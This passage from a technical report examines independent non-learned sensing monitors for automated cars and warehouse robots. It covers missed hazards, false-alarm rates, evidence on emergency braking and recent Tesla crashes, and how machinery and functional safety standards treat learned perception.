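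Engineers could also extend the proposed comparison of a learned monitor with a fixed lidar rule to separate the effect of sensor physics from that of learning. They would add a lidar network and a fixed radar rule, and test them all on the obstacles that a camera network missed. If the fixed lidar rule caught many obstacles that the lidar network missed, at the same rate of false alarms, the benefit would come from the lack of training. If the radar rule caught obstacles that both lidar channels missed, the benefit would come from the different sensor.

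## Missed hazards and needless stops

An independent sensing path misses some hazards and stops the car for some things that pose no danger. Adding one helps only if it prevents more harm than its needless stops cause.

### What a simple detector misses

The table lists hazards that detectors with fixed rules handle poorly, and what designers can do about each.

| Hazard | Why a simple detector can miss it | Design response |
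|---|---|---|
| Low or thin objects | They fit between beams | More closely spaced beams, or a lower speed |
| Glass | Laser light passes through it | Ultrasonic sensors at low speed, or opaque strips on the glass |
| Overhanging loads | They sit above a scanner that sweeps one plane | A second plane, or a sensor that measures in three dimensions |
| Drop-offs | Nothing stands up to reflect a pulse | A sensor that must receive a reflection from the ground |
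| Fast crossing traffic | It enters the field of view too late | A wider view, and a lower speed at junctions |
| Stationary objects, for some radars | Software discards echoes that match the road's | Radar with finer angular resolution, or lidar |

Many warehouse robots carry a safety scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane near the floor. The scanner detects a person's legs, but its beam passes beneath a tabletop or the raised forks of a lift truck, which the upper part of the robot can hit. On the road, if pipes stick out two metres behind a truck, a scanner at bumper height measures the distance to the truck's body and overstates the free space by two metres.

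To detect a descending staircase or the edge of a loading dock, designers aim a sensor at the floor ahead and program the robot to stop unless a reflection returns from the expected distance. For a sensor mounted half a metre above the floor and aimed at a point one metre ahead, that distance is 1.12 metres. The rule also stops the robot at a puddle or a black mat that reflects too little light back to the sensor.

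How far a detector must see down a side road depends on how long the car takes to stop. A car at 15 m/s with half a second of delay and braking at 7.5 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop. In that time, a vehicle on the side road travelling at 20 m/s covers 50 metres, so the detector needs a clear view 50 metres down the side road, which a building on the corner may block. If the car approaches at 5 m/s, it stops in about 1.2 seconds, and the detector needs a clear view of only about 23 metres.

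Some car radars have trouble with stopped vehicles. A car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stopped truck, a road sign and a bridge at the same speed, so speed alone doesn't distinguish them. A radar beam 4 degrees wide covers 7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, about two lanes, so the radar can't determine which lane an echo comes from. Braking for every such echo would make the car undrivable, so some designs ignore stationary echoes. A monitor that relied on such a radar would miss the parked fire engine or broken-down truck that the main system is also known to miss.

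Needless stops can leave the car worse off than it was without the extra path, but a gap in the path's coverage does not, as long as nobody lets the car drive faster because the path is there.

### False alarms and the cost of confirming them

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a false alarm, the car stops needlessly about once every

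$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 28 \text{ hours}$$

of driving. At an average of 25 mph this is one needless stop every 700 miles or so. Waymo's fleet, at about 4 million miles a week, would make nearly 6,000 of them a week.

Real emergencies are much rarer than needless stops. If the main system dangerously misses an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the monitor catches every such miss, the car makes about 360 needless stops for each useful one.

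The usual remedy is to require the same reading in several consecutive checks. This works well against random noise but badly against false readings that persist, such as those from a patch of spray or a reflection from a wet road, which often last longer than a tenth of a second. Suppose a detector makes ten checks a second and gives a false reading in one check out of 1,000. If a single reading could stop the car, it would stop every 100 seconds. If errors in successive checks are independent, three in a row happen once in a billion checks, or about once in 28,000 hours. But if false readings start once in 1,000 checks and each has an even chance of persisting to the next check, a quarter of them last for at least three checks, and the car stops every 400 seconds.

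Waiting for a third reading also adds 0.2 seconds of delay, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres. In the Perception Simplex example, the extra delay lowers the permitted speed from 52 to 48 km/h. The car in Tempe travelled almost 20 metres during Uber's one-second pause before emergency manoeuvres.

Real obstacles can fail the test too. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of checks, and each check is independent, the chance of three detections in a row within the first four checks is only 80%. Accepting any three detections in the last four checks raises this to 95%, but also lets more false alarms through.

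### The record of automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking provides the best available evidence on how a separate braking system performs in traffic. Carmakers and NHTSA pool data on it through a partnership called PARTS, whose *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 41.8% for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Systems designed to brake for pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal injury crashes involving them by only 8.5%.

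These figures say little about needless braking because of the way the study measured exposure. In its simplest form, the method estimates effectiveness as

$$E = 1 - \frac{S_1/C_1}{S_0/C_0},$$

where $S$ counts crashes in which the car hit the one in front, $C$ counts crashes in which another car hit it from behind, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without emergency braking. The second kind of crash stands in for distance driven, on the assumption that emergency braking doesn't affect it. But a car that brakes for nothing is more likely to be hit from behind. Suppose 100 crashes of each type become 60 and 120 once cars have the system. The true reduction in crashes with the car in front is 40%, but the formula gives 50%. The extra crashes from behind make the system look better.

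*Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (PARTS, 2025) tested this assumption separately, using odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles. It found that vehicles with emergency braking were rear-ended less often per mile than vehicles without it, or about equally often. This is reassuring, but the study covers only small SUVs and pickups from model years 2018 to 2023.

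An older study, *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), reached a different result. It compared insured cars in 22 states between 2010 and 2014. Cars with a collision warning and emergency braking hit the vehicle in front 50% less often, but were hit from behind 20% more often. If both types of crash were equally common beforehand, the total would still fall by 15%. The increase also doesn't prove that the cars braked needlessly, since a car that stops hard for a real obstacle also risks being hit from behind. But cars with low-speed systems that braked without a warning were hit from behind 12% less often. Needless braking may be rarer in later systems, and more of the cars behind them now have emergency braking too.

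PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with automatic emergency braking made up an unusually large share of those that hit the vehicle in front on curves, on wintry surfaces or with older drivers. On a curve, a sensor pointing straight ahead detects the vehicle in the lane late. On ice, a car that can brake at only 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s, compared with 15 metres at 7.5 m/s², not counting any delay before braking starts. The study can't confirm either explanation, because it found only associations and had no data on whether the system was on.

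None of this evidence measures a non-learned path directly, because many emergency braking systems contain trained models and they back up a human driver rather than an automated one. The benefit could be smaller in an automated car, because a hard scene can affect both of its channels, whereas a driver's distraction or tiredness doesn't affect a radar.

Complaints about needless braking have reached regulators and courts. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints that Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars had braked without cause, and it opened one into Honda's emergency braking the same month. Complaints can't show how often needless braking happens, because nobody knows how many drivers experienced it without complaining or whether something was in the road. Tesla also faces a class action in the United States and a case in Australia. According to HotNews.ro's *Mașini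 Tesla puse pe autopilot s-au oprit în mijlocul autostrăzii în SUA*, the Australian judge suggested that an independent auditor examine Tesla's internal engineering systems, after delays in handing over evidence.

### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

Two fatal crashes from October 2025 became widely known in August 2026. On 6 October, at about 9.25 pm, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old male driver. The Florida Highway Patrol said it didn't know why the car had stopped. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a pickup hit a Tesla from behind on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver died at the scene.

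The link to driver assistance comes from redacted reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) matches one report to the Florida crash. That report lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", the car's movement as "Stopped" and its speed as 0 mph. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) matches another report, with the same three entries, to the Arizona crash. Police there had said only that two vehicles were involved, so the claim that the Tesla was stationary depends on the filing and on Lambert's match.

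The filings don't give the reason for either stop. Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was one the system was meant for. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* lists what remains unknown, including which of Tesla's two systems was on, whether the car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and whether the driver had fallen asleep or become ill. Carmakers must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a report doesn't show that the system caused the stop. Outsiders can't easily check Tesla's systems elsewhere either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator, which approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April, sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

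Why the cars stopped matters for the design of monitors. If they braked for nothing, the fault was a false alarm. But some driver-assistance systems deliberately halt the car in its lane when the driver stops responding. If that happened here, the systems may have detected a real problem and responded dangerously.

Other crashes involve the opposite error. On 31 May 2026, a Tesla hit a truck that had overturned across two lanes of Interstate 75 in Florida, killing two of the Tesla's passengers and a man who had stopped to help. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three* cites Electrek's finding that Tesla's filing lists driver assistance as engaged and the speed as 71 mph, which may not be the speed at impact. If a lidar rule had detected the truck at 75 metres and the car had braked from 71 mph at 7.5 m/s² after half a second, it would have hit the truck at about 25 mph.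 In October, another Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in California and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but Digital Trends says investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

These cases can't show which error is more common. Electrek counts 4,669 reported Tesla crashes with driver assistance since 2019, 69 of them fatal. Without the miles driven or the causes, the count doesn't give a rate for either missed obstacles or needless stops.

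### Slowing before stopping

Much of the danger of a false alarm comes from braking hard. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7.5 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 7.5 m/s², the cars collide with a closing speed of about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s², the gap never falls below 24 metres.

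A monitor can therefore match its response to the strength of the evidence and the time available:

1. It limits the car's speed when the sensors can't see far enough, for example in fog or near a blind corner.
2. It slows the car gently when one or two readings suggest an obstacle.
3. It moves the car to a safe place, such as a hard shoulder, when a sensor has failed but the road ahead is still clear.
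4. It brakes hard when several readings confirm an obstacle within the stopping distance.

Braking gently while waiting for confirmation also recovers some of the stopping distance that the wait adds. If a car at 15 m/s slows at 2 m/s² during the 0.2 seconds it waits for a third reading, it stops about 80 centimetres shorter than if it had coasted, which is about a quarter of the 3 metres the wait adds.

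Pulling over is the hardest response for a simple monitor, because it requires locating the shoulder and detecting traffic coming up behind. A forward-facing distance rule does neither. The main controller can keep an escape path ready at all times, and the monitor can check it while everything still works. The path goes out of date within seconds as traffic moves, so the car can follow it only briefly without fresh sensing. Stopping in the lane requires much less information, but on a freeway at night it leaves the occupants in the path of traffic. Some robots can't stop immediately and safely either, because they fall over when they lose power.

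### When the two channels disagree

If the monitor detects an obstacle and the main system doesn't, the car needs a rule for choosing between them. When learned perception identifies the obstacle as, say, a plastic bag, designers could let it turn a hard stop into gentle slowing but never cancel the response. This compromise is safer than letting it cancel the stop, because a confident wrong label could then defeat the monitor.

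A planner and a safety monitor can disagree even when both detect the same real obstacle. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, considers a design in which a commander plans the car's path and a monitor calculates the free space where the car can drive safely. A checker sends the path to the brakes and steering only if all of it lies in that free space. The monitor is simpler than the commander and measures less precisely. Suppose it places the edge of a parked van 30 centimetres too far out. If the commander plans a safe path 20 centimetres from the van, the checker rejects it and the car may brake needlessly.

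To fix this, Mehmed and colleagues have the monitor send its free space $M$ to the commander, which plans only inside the overlap with its own free space $C$, $C \cap M$. Any such path lies inside $M$, so the checker accepts it. The path also lies inside $C$, so a faulty monitor can't make the commander drive through space that the commander has classified as occupied. If the commander misses a pedestrian whom the monitor detects, the overlap excludes the space she occupies, so the commander plans a path around her.

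The researchers wrote this design as an abstract model and compared it with an ideal system that never fails. They used k-induction, which proves that a property always holds by showing that it holds for the first $k$ steps, and that whenever it holds for $k$ steps in a row it also holds for the next. An expert took less than a month to build the model and proof, and a laptop checked it in seconds. According to the proof, if the commander works correctly, the checker passes its ideal path unless the monitor or the checker has failed. This is what Mehmed and colleagues mean by an absence of false positives, and it depends on several assumptions:

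- At most one of the commander, the monitor's perception and the checker fails at a time, and they fail independently.
- A broken checker passes no path at all, so a backup system takes over.
- When the commander and the monitor both work correctly, their free spaces overlap enough to contain a path.
- The two exchange their free spaces in time to use them.

The third assumption leaves out the most troublesome needless stops. If a lidar rule mistakes a cloud of spray for a wall across the road, the overlap contains no path and the car stops. The model treats this as a monitor failure, in which case the proof allows the checker to reject every path. The proof therefore rules out stops caused by disagreements over precision, but not stops for phantom obstacles. Even this limited result follows almost directly from the model's definition of a correct commander as one whose paths pass the check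 whenever the monitor is correct.

Timing can also bring the disputes back. If the commander plans with a free-space estimate 100 milliseconds older than the checker's, a vehicle crossing at 15 m/s has moved 1.5 metres in that time, and the checker may reject a path that was acceptable when the commander planned it. The proof does not cover missed hazards, where the monitor accepts an unsafe path. Mehmed and colleagues leave that case to diverse design and certification.

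### Comparing harm prevented with harm caused

Let $H$ be the number of injury crashes per million miles that the main system causes by missing obstacles, and $c$ the share that the independent path prevents. Let $f$ be the number of needless hard stops per million miles, and $j$ the average number of injury crashes each one causes. The path reduces injury crashes if

$$cH > fj.$$

One false alarm in a million checks gives an $f$ of about 1,440 at an average speed of 25 mph. Suppose one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a crash from behind, and a quarter of those crashes injure someone. The stops then cause 0.36 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's fleet has about 0.7 per million miles from all causes, so the path would have to prevent about half of those to offset the ones it causes. With one false alarm in 100 million checks, the stops would cause 0.0036 injury crashes per million miles,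 and the path would need to prevent only about one in 200. The assumed crash risk is a guess, but a false-alarm rate that sounds tiny may still be too high for a fleet that already crashes rarely.

A developer could measure both sides of the trade-off by fitting the independent sensing path to every car in a fleet and letting it brake in a randomly chosen half. In the other half, it would only record when it would have braked. Both groups would run the same software in the same cities and weather. The crash count would have to include crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* reports that an early study of emergency braking left these out.

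Such a trial would need about 500 million miles in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in injury crashes from Waymo's current rate. At 4 million miles a week across both halves, that would take roughly five years. The silent recordings would give useful results much sooner. Reviewers could count how often the path would have braked for a real obstacle that the main system had missed, and how often it would have braked needlessly. They would still need the cars with active braking to learn how often a needless stop leads to a crash.

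## Requirements for robots and industrial machinery

Factories and warehouses already depend on independent non-learned sensing to stop machines before they reach people. The usual device is a safety laser scanner, and most of the rules that govern it are older than learned perception. Rules on AI are now being added to them.

### How a safety laser scanner works

A rotating mirror sweeps a pulsed laser beam across a flat plane, on a mobile robot usually within 20 cm of the floor. Like other lidars, the scanner calculates distance from the time $t$ that each pulse takes to return and the speed of light $c$:

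$$d = \frac{ct}{2}.$$

A pulse reflected off a leg 1.6 metres away returns after about 11 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. If the scanner takes a reading every half degree, neighbouring beams are 1.4 cm apart at that distance, so at least five of them hit a leg 7 cm wide.

An engineer defines a protective field, the area that must be empty while the machine moves. The scanner compares each distance it measures with the distance to the edge of the field in that direction. If something lies inside the field, usually for at least two sweeps in a row, the scanner triggers a protective stop, whether the object is a person or a pallet. Many scanners also have a larger warning field that only slows the machine.

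The scanner holds two output wires at 24 volts while the field is clear and lets the voltage drop when a person enters, which stops the machine. A cut cable or a power failure therefore also stops the machine, as does a failed self-test. The scanner uses two wires because a short circuit could keep one of them live.

### How long the protective field has to be

Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 m/s, needs 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 1 m/s². The response time covers the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. The robot stops within

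$$1.5 \times 0.3 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.45 + 1.125 \approx 1.6 \text{ m}.$$

Designers then add 10 cm for measurement error, 11 cm for worn brakes (a tenth of the braking distance) and 15 cm because toes stick out further than the shin that the scanner detects, which extends the field to about 1.9 metres.

At half the speed, the robot needs only 0.5 metres before allowances. A field long enough for full speed would stop it at narrow doorways, so most robots switch to shorter fields as they slow down. The speed measurement is then part of the safety function, because a robot that underestimates its speed selects a field that is too short.

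The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. A person walking towards the robot at that speed meets it 0.5 seconds after entering the 1.6-metre field, while the robot is still moving at about 1.3 m/s. Even when the scanner works correctly, a field of this length protects only people who stop or step aside.

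### What the machinery standards require

None of the main machinery standards explicitly requires sensing to be free of trained models. They require several kinds of evidence, some of which are harder to provide for learned sensing than others.

ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from PL a to PL e. At PL d, the usual level for detecting people around mobile robots, a safety function may have at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard also sorts designs into categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and category 2 adds periodic tests. Categories 3 and 4 normally have two channels, so that no single fault disables the safety function. Category 4 designs must also withstand an accumulation of undetected faults.

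For categories 2 to 4, designers score their protection against common-cause failure and need at least 65 points out of 100. The established scoring table awards these points:

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
| Physical separation of the channels | 15 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overpressure and similar stresses | 15 |
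| Protection against heat, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Failure analysis | 5 |
| Trained designers | 5 |

Two identical channels can score 80 points, so the standard does not require diversity. Two copies of one neural network on separate, well-shielded computers could pass this check and both miss the same person. The limit on dangerous failures wouldn't expose the problem either, because it mainly concerns hardware faults. The network would have difficulty meeting the standard's software requirements, which call for a specification and tests against it.

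Part 3 of IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensors, covers laser scanners and includes a test with a dark object that reflects 1.8% of the light. The scanner must detect such test objects inside the protective field with a probability of at least $1 - 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which allows about one miss in 3.4 million. Manufacturers can support this figure without millions of trials because a scanner's distance readings roughly follow a normal distribution around the true value. The chance of an error of more than five standard deviations in the dangerous direction is then $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. If the standard deviation is 1.3 cm, the manufacturer adds a margin of 6.5 cm.

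Nobody knows a comparable curve for a neural network's misses. Showing the same probability directly would take about 10 million independent detections without a miss, by the zero-failure calculation. The part of IEC 61496 on laser sensors prescribes a physical principle, but its detection requirement could in theory also apply to a trained model.

ISO 3691-4, revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. It requires PL d for detecting people, and the tests use two cylinders. One, 7 cm wide and 40 cm high, stands upright and represents a leg. The other, 20 cm thick and 60 cm long, lies on the floor and represents a body. The truck must stop before its rigid parts hit either one. A simple distance rule can fully satisfy this test. A learned person detector might fail it because a cylinder doesn't look like a person, and passing would reveal little about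 how well the detector finds people.

In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the series' new third part focuses on what users must do to operate the robots safely every day. This matters for sensing because brakes wear and scanner windows get dirty after delivery.

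ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. The 2011 edition set PL d with category 3 as the default for safety functions, while the new one specifies requirements function by function. It also takes in the rules for robots that share their workspace with people. One method, speed and separation monitoring, stops the robot before a person comes closer than

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

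Here $S_h$ is the distance the person moves before the robot stops, $S_r$ is the distance the robot moves before it starts braking, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensing zone before the sensor responds, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. With a robot moving at 1 m/s, 0.3 seconds of response and 0.3 seconds of braking, the first three terms come to 0.96 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 1.41 metres. A learned sensor could supply the person's position if its maker could justify a value for $Z_d$, but no finite value accounts for a person the sensor misses, because there is then no position to correct.

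### Does IEC 61508 ban AI?

PL d corresponds roughly to SIL 2 in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which many machinery standards draw. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 states that AI is "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, because it may make software harder to understand, predict, verify and test. Engineers often make the stronger claim that the standard bans AI at these levels, which would exclude learned sensing from most protective stops.

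The entry is narrower than the claim because it covers only the use of AI to correct faults. It appears in a table of software architecture techniques as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", alongside retrying a failed operation and continuing with reduced performance. *AI at work* (2021) adds that at SIL 1 the table neither recommends the technique nor advises against it, and that another part of the standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. That description refers to rules derived from a specification, which fits the expert systems of the 1990s better than a neural network that detects people.

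In IEC 61508, "not recommended" is also weaker than "forbidden". A developer who uses such a technique has to justify it during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. The claim is therefore wrong, because the entry is not about perception and does not ban the technique.

Learned perception still has trouble meeting the rest of the standard. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets the entry as a rule about fault correction, but still concludes that learned software cannot directly meet functional safety requirements. It lists as obstacles white-box verification (checking a program by inspecting its internal logic) and the lack of a standard process for controlling risk during training and retraining. It also treats training as a form of dynamic reconfiguration, another technique in the table. That objection applies strongly to a robot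 that keeps learning at work, but only weakly to a network whose weights stay fixed after release.

The most detailed comparison is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One annex interprets each of the software techniques in IEC 61508 for AI. Many still apply, such as fault detection, functional testing and version tracking. Coding standards work for the program libraries that run a network but are very difficult to apply to the network itself, and formal verification is hardly possible for the whole system.

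The missing specification is a problem here too, because somebody has to define every form a pedestrian may take, including a person in a wheelchair. TR 5469 cites IEC 61496 as a partial solution. That standard breaks person detection down into smaller functions, such as returning a value within a stated tolerance for a certain number of pixels or measurements. Engineers can apply this method to any software, learned or not. It makes part of the task testable, but it doesn't show that a network that meets the tolerance on test objects will also detect a person in an unusual posture.

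Functional safety standards first determine the SIL and then prescribe measures for it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that this approach can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes that developers instead write an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures they chose are sufficient for one particular machine. This is more flexible, but it leaves more to the judgement of the assessor, who could accept a learned sensor on good evidence or on a persuasive document with little evidence.

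### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. The examples in the table apply its definitions to a warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automated decisions within the safety system | A network that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no automated decisions | A network that helps diagnose a dirty scanner window |
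| B1 | Used only in development, where it can make automated decisions about the function | A tool that sets the scanner's filter thresholds |
| B2 | Used only in development, without such decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that often drives close to people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that counts parcels |

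It then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review class I. Class II needs additional methods that developers can identify, such as extra testing. For class III, there are no known methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. A product can contain more than one class. The C++ libraries beneath a network can be class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

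The level and the class together determine what a developer can do. A class II network may trigger a protective stop if it meets appropriate requirements. There is no recognised way to use a class III network at levels A1 to C, while level D accepts any class. A network may learn during operation only at level D. The scheme therefore allows learned sensing in a safety function if the developer can show that the network belongs in class II. However, TR 5469 describes the scheme as an example, and as a technical report it contains no binding requirements.

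The class boundary is also less definite than it looks because it depends on the available evidence. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, Ladkin (2024) considers it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications. If he is right, a developer who assigns a person detector to class II is assuming an answer to that question.

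### Non-AI safety functions around an AI-controlled machine

The scheme also affects robots whose scanner contains no learning, because their learned main controller needs a usage level too. Level D would let the developer use any network. TR 5469 allows Level D if segregation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function, and gives a hypervisor as an example of such separation. Nesti and colleagues built their rover this way.

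But a hypervisor separates only software. TR 5469 gives, as an example of level C, an AI technique that changes how often the machine needs its safety system. A learned planner does this when it drives through crowds or takes corners faster. On a strict reading, most learned controllers would be at level C, where a class III network has no recognised route. The developer could argue for level D by limiting the robot's speed with separate safety hardware and sizing the protective field for that limit, so that the scanner can handle anything the planner does. The argument fails for hazards outside the field, such as a tabletop above the scanner's plane.

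Protecting an AI-controlled machine with non-AI safety functions is one of the three uses that TR 5469 covers. *AI at work* notes that an earlier ISO/IEC report, published in 2020, offered only this solution for safety-critical functions, in the form of conventional devices such as light barriers. The 2024 report describes three architectures and says that one of them can be sufficient:

- As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches to a simpler backup, which may do no more than cut the power.
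- A supervisor confines the AI's commands to a safe range.
- Several learned models work in parallel, and a vote or average decides the output.

The backup in the first design must not use AI, but the monitor may. A developer who uses a learned monitor must justify it by considering how independent it is of the main system. TR 5469 pays much less attention to the monitor's sensing, listing different sensors as one way to achieve diversity, alongside separate teams, training data and labelling rules. A robot could therefore follow the first design and still feed the monitor and the main controller from one camera. This gap is surprising because TR 5469 warns elsewhere that classifiers often fail silently.

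The third design is the weakest of the three for detecting people. Developers may support it by showing through simulation that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, networks trained on the same images made highly correlated errors, which suggests that redundant networks will rarely be free of such failures. A simulation also can't reveal a shared weakness to something its designers left out, such as a glass door.

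### The revision of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is close to being replaced. Voting on the new Part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the document as in development. The final draft of the software part entered the approval process on 1 June, according to IEC. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. TR 5469 states that the entry on AI for fault correction is under review for a future edition.

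The new edition's draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies the standard directly to class I software and, in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. It doesn't extend the standard to class III software, although according to a note, integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it. A supplier could therefore truthfully sell a computer for a class III person detector as SIL 2, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that the detection was also SIL 2.

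Much now depends on TS 22440, because the new Part 1 refers to outside guidance on AI instead of setting out its own methods. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing TS 22440, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Its first part contains requirements, the second guidance and the third examples. The examples were still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If the new IEC 61508 appears before the requirements in TS 22440 are final, developers of class II software will have a standard that accepts their technology but not the additional rules it refers to.

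According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers both AI inside a safety function and non-AI safety functions around a machine that uses AI. Neither its scope nor the draft scope of IEC 61508 requires non-learned sensing. Designers who choose it still have an advantage, because they can use a laser scanner under the existing rules without waiting for new ones. The new hardware part also adds requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC, and these will affect every design with two channels.

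### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Makers of most machinery may assess their own products, but they may not do so alone for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" or for machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated for the purpose, must take part in those assessments.

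The regulation therefore permits learned sensing in a safety function, but the maker can't be the only one to assess it. It also requires machines with software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. These logs could help investigators after an accident. They are less useful for finding missed detections, because a detector that overlooks a person may record only that the way was clear.

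The term "self-evolving" is ambiguous. It could cover only systems that keep learning in use, in which case a person detector with fixed weights might not be subject to the stricter procedure, or it could cover any safety function whose behaviour came from training. The narrow reading would exempt most learned sensors that a careful manufacturer would consider, because hardly anyone wants a protective stop to change by itself after testing. It would also leave the main danger unaddressed, because a fixed network can fail to detect a person without any warning, just as one that keeps learning can.

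### New sensors and learned person detection

Certified protective sensors now include cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors as well as two-dimensional laser scanners. In the 2000s, Pilz introduced SafetyEYE, which uses three cameras to monitor the space around a machine from above. SICK's safeVisionary2, a 3D camera that measures the travel time of infrared light for each pixel, is rated PL c. Inxpect's safety radars detect movement and can work in dust that would block a camera's view. They are rated PL d, as is an ultrasonic safety sensor from Pepperl+Fuchs.

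These devices measure distance, movement or changes in a monitored space, and don't need to recognise a person. A 3D camera can detect tabletops that a 2D scanner misses. PL c allows up to three times as many dangerous failures per hour as PL d, so a PL c camera can usually supplement a PL d scanner but not replace it.

Learned person detection has entered workplaces mostly through warning systems, such as cameras on forklift trucks that alert the driver to pedestrians. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the truck is no less safe than it would be without the camera, as long as the driver hasn't come to rely on the alerts. Under TR 5469, these systems are level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical.

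A learned detector that triggers a PL d stop by itself would need far more evidence. TR 5469 recommends testing human detection on a large database sized to the target failure rate. If the target is one dangerous miss per million hours, showing that the detector meets it with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous miss. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would need about six months to accumulate those hours. The software version would have to stay the same throughout, and another sensor would have to reveal every miss. A large operator could run such a test, but the result would hold only for workplaces similar to those in the test.

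A learned detector could be of considerable benefit, because it could let the robot pass close to pallets and keep further away from people. The safest way to use it is to let it make the robot more cautious, for instance by enlarging the field when it recognises a person, while the scanner's minimum field stays in force. If the detector then misses a person, only the additional margin is lost.

### Stop categories and robots that fall over

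All of these sensors trigger a stop, and the rules assume that stopping makes a machine safe. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Stop category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The machine's drives lose power immediately |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and then loses power |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power |

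ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be stop category 0 or 1, with at least performance level (PL) c. The standard does not require non-learned sensing of the surroundings for this function, because a person detects the danger. A protective stop may also be category 2 if a safety function monitors whether the machine stays still.

A legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid, uniform rod, its head hits the floor at

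$$\sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.7} \approx 7.1 \text{ m/s},$$

or 25 km/h, and could strike anyone within 1.7 metres. Boston Dynamics gives developers two options for its four-legged robot Spot. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other lets the robot settle on the ground first, which resembles a category 1 stop.

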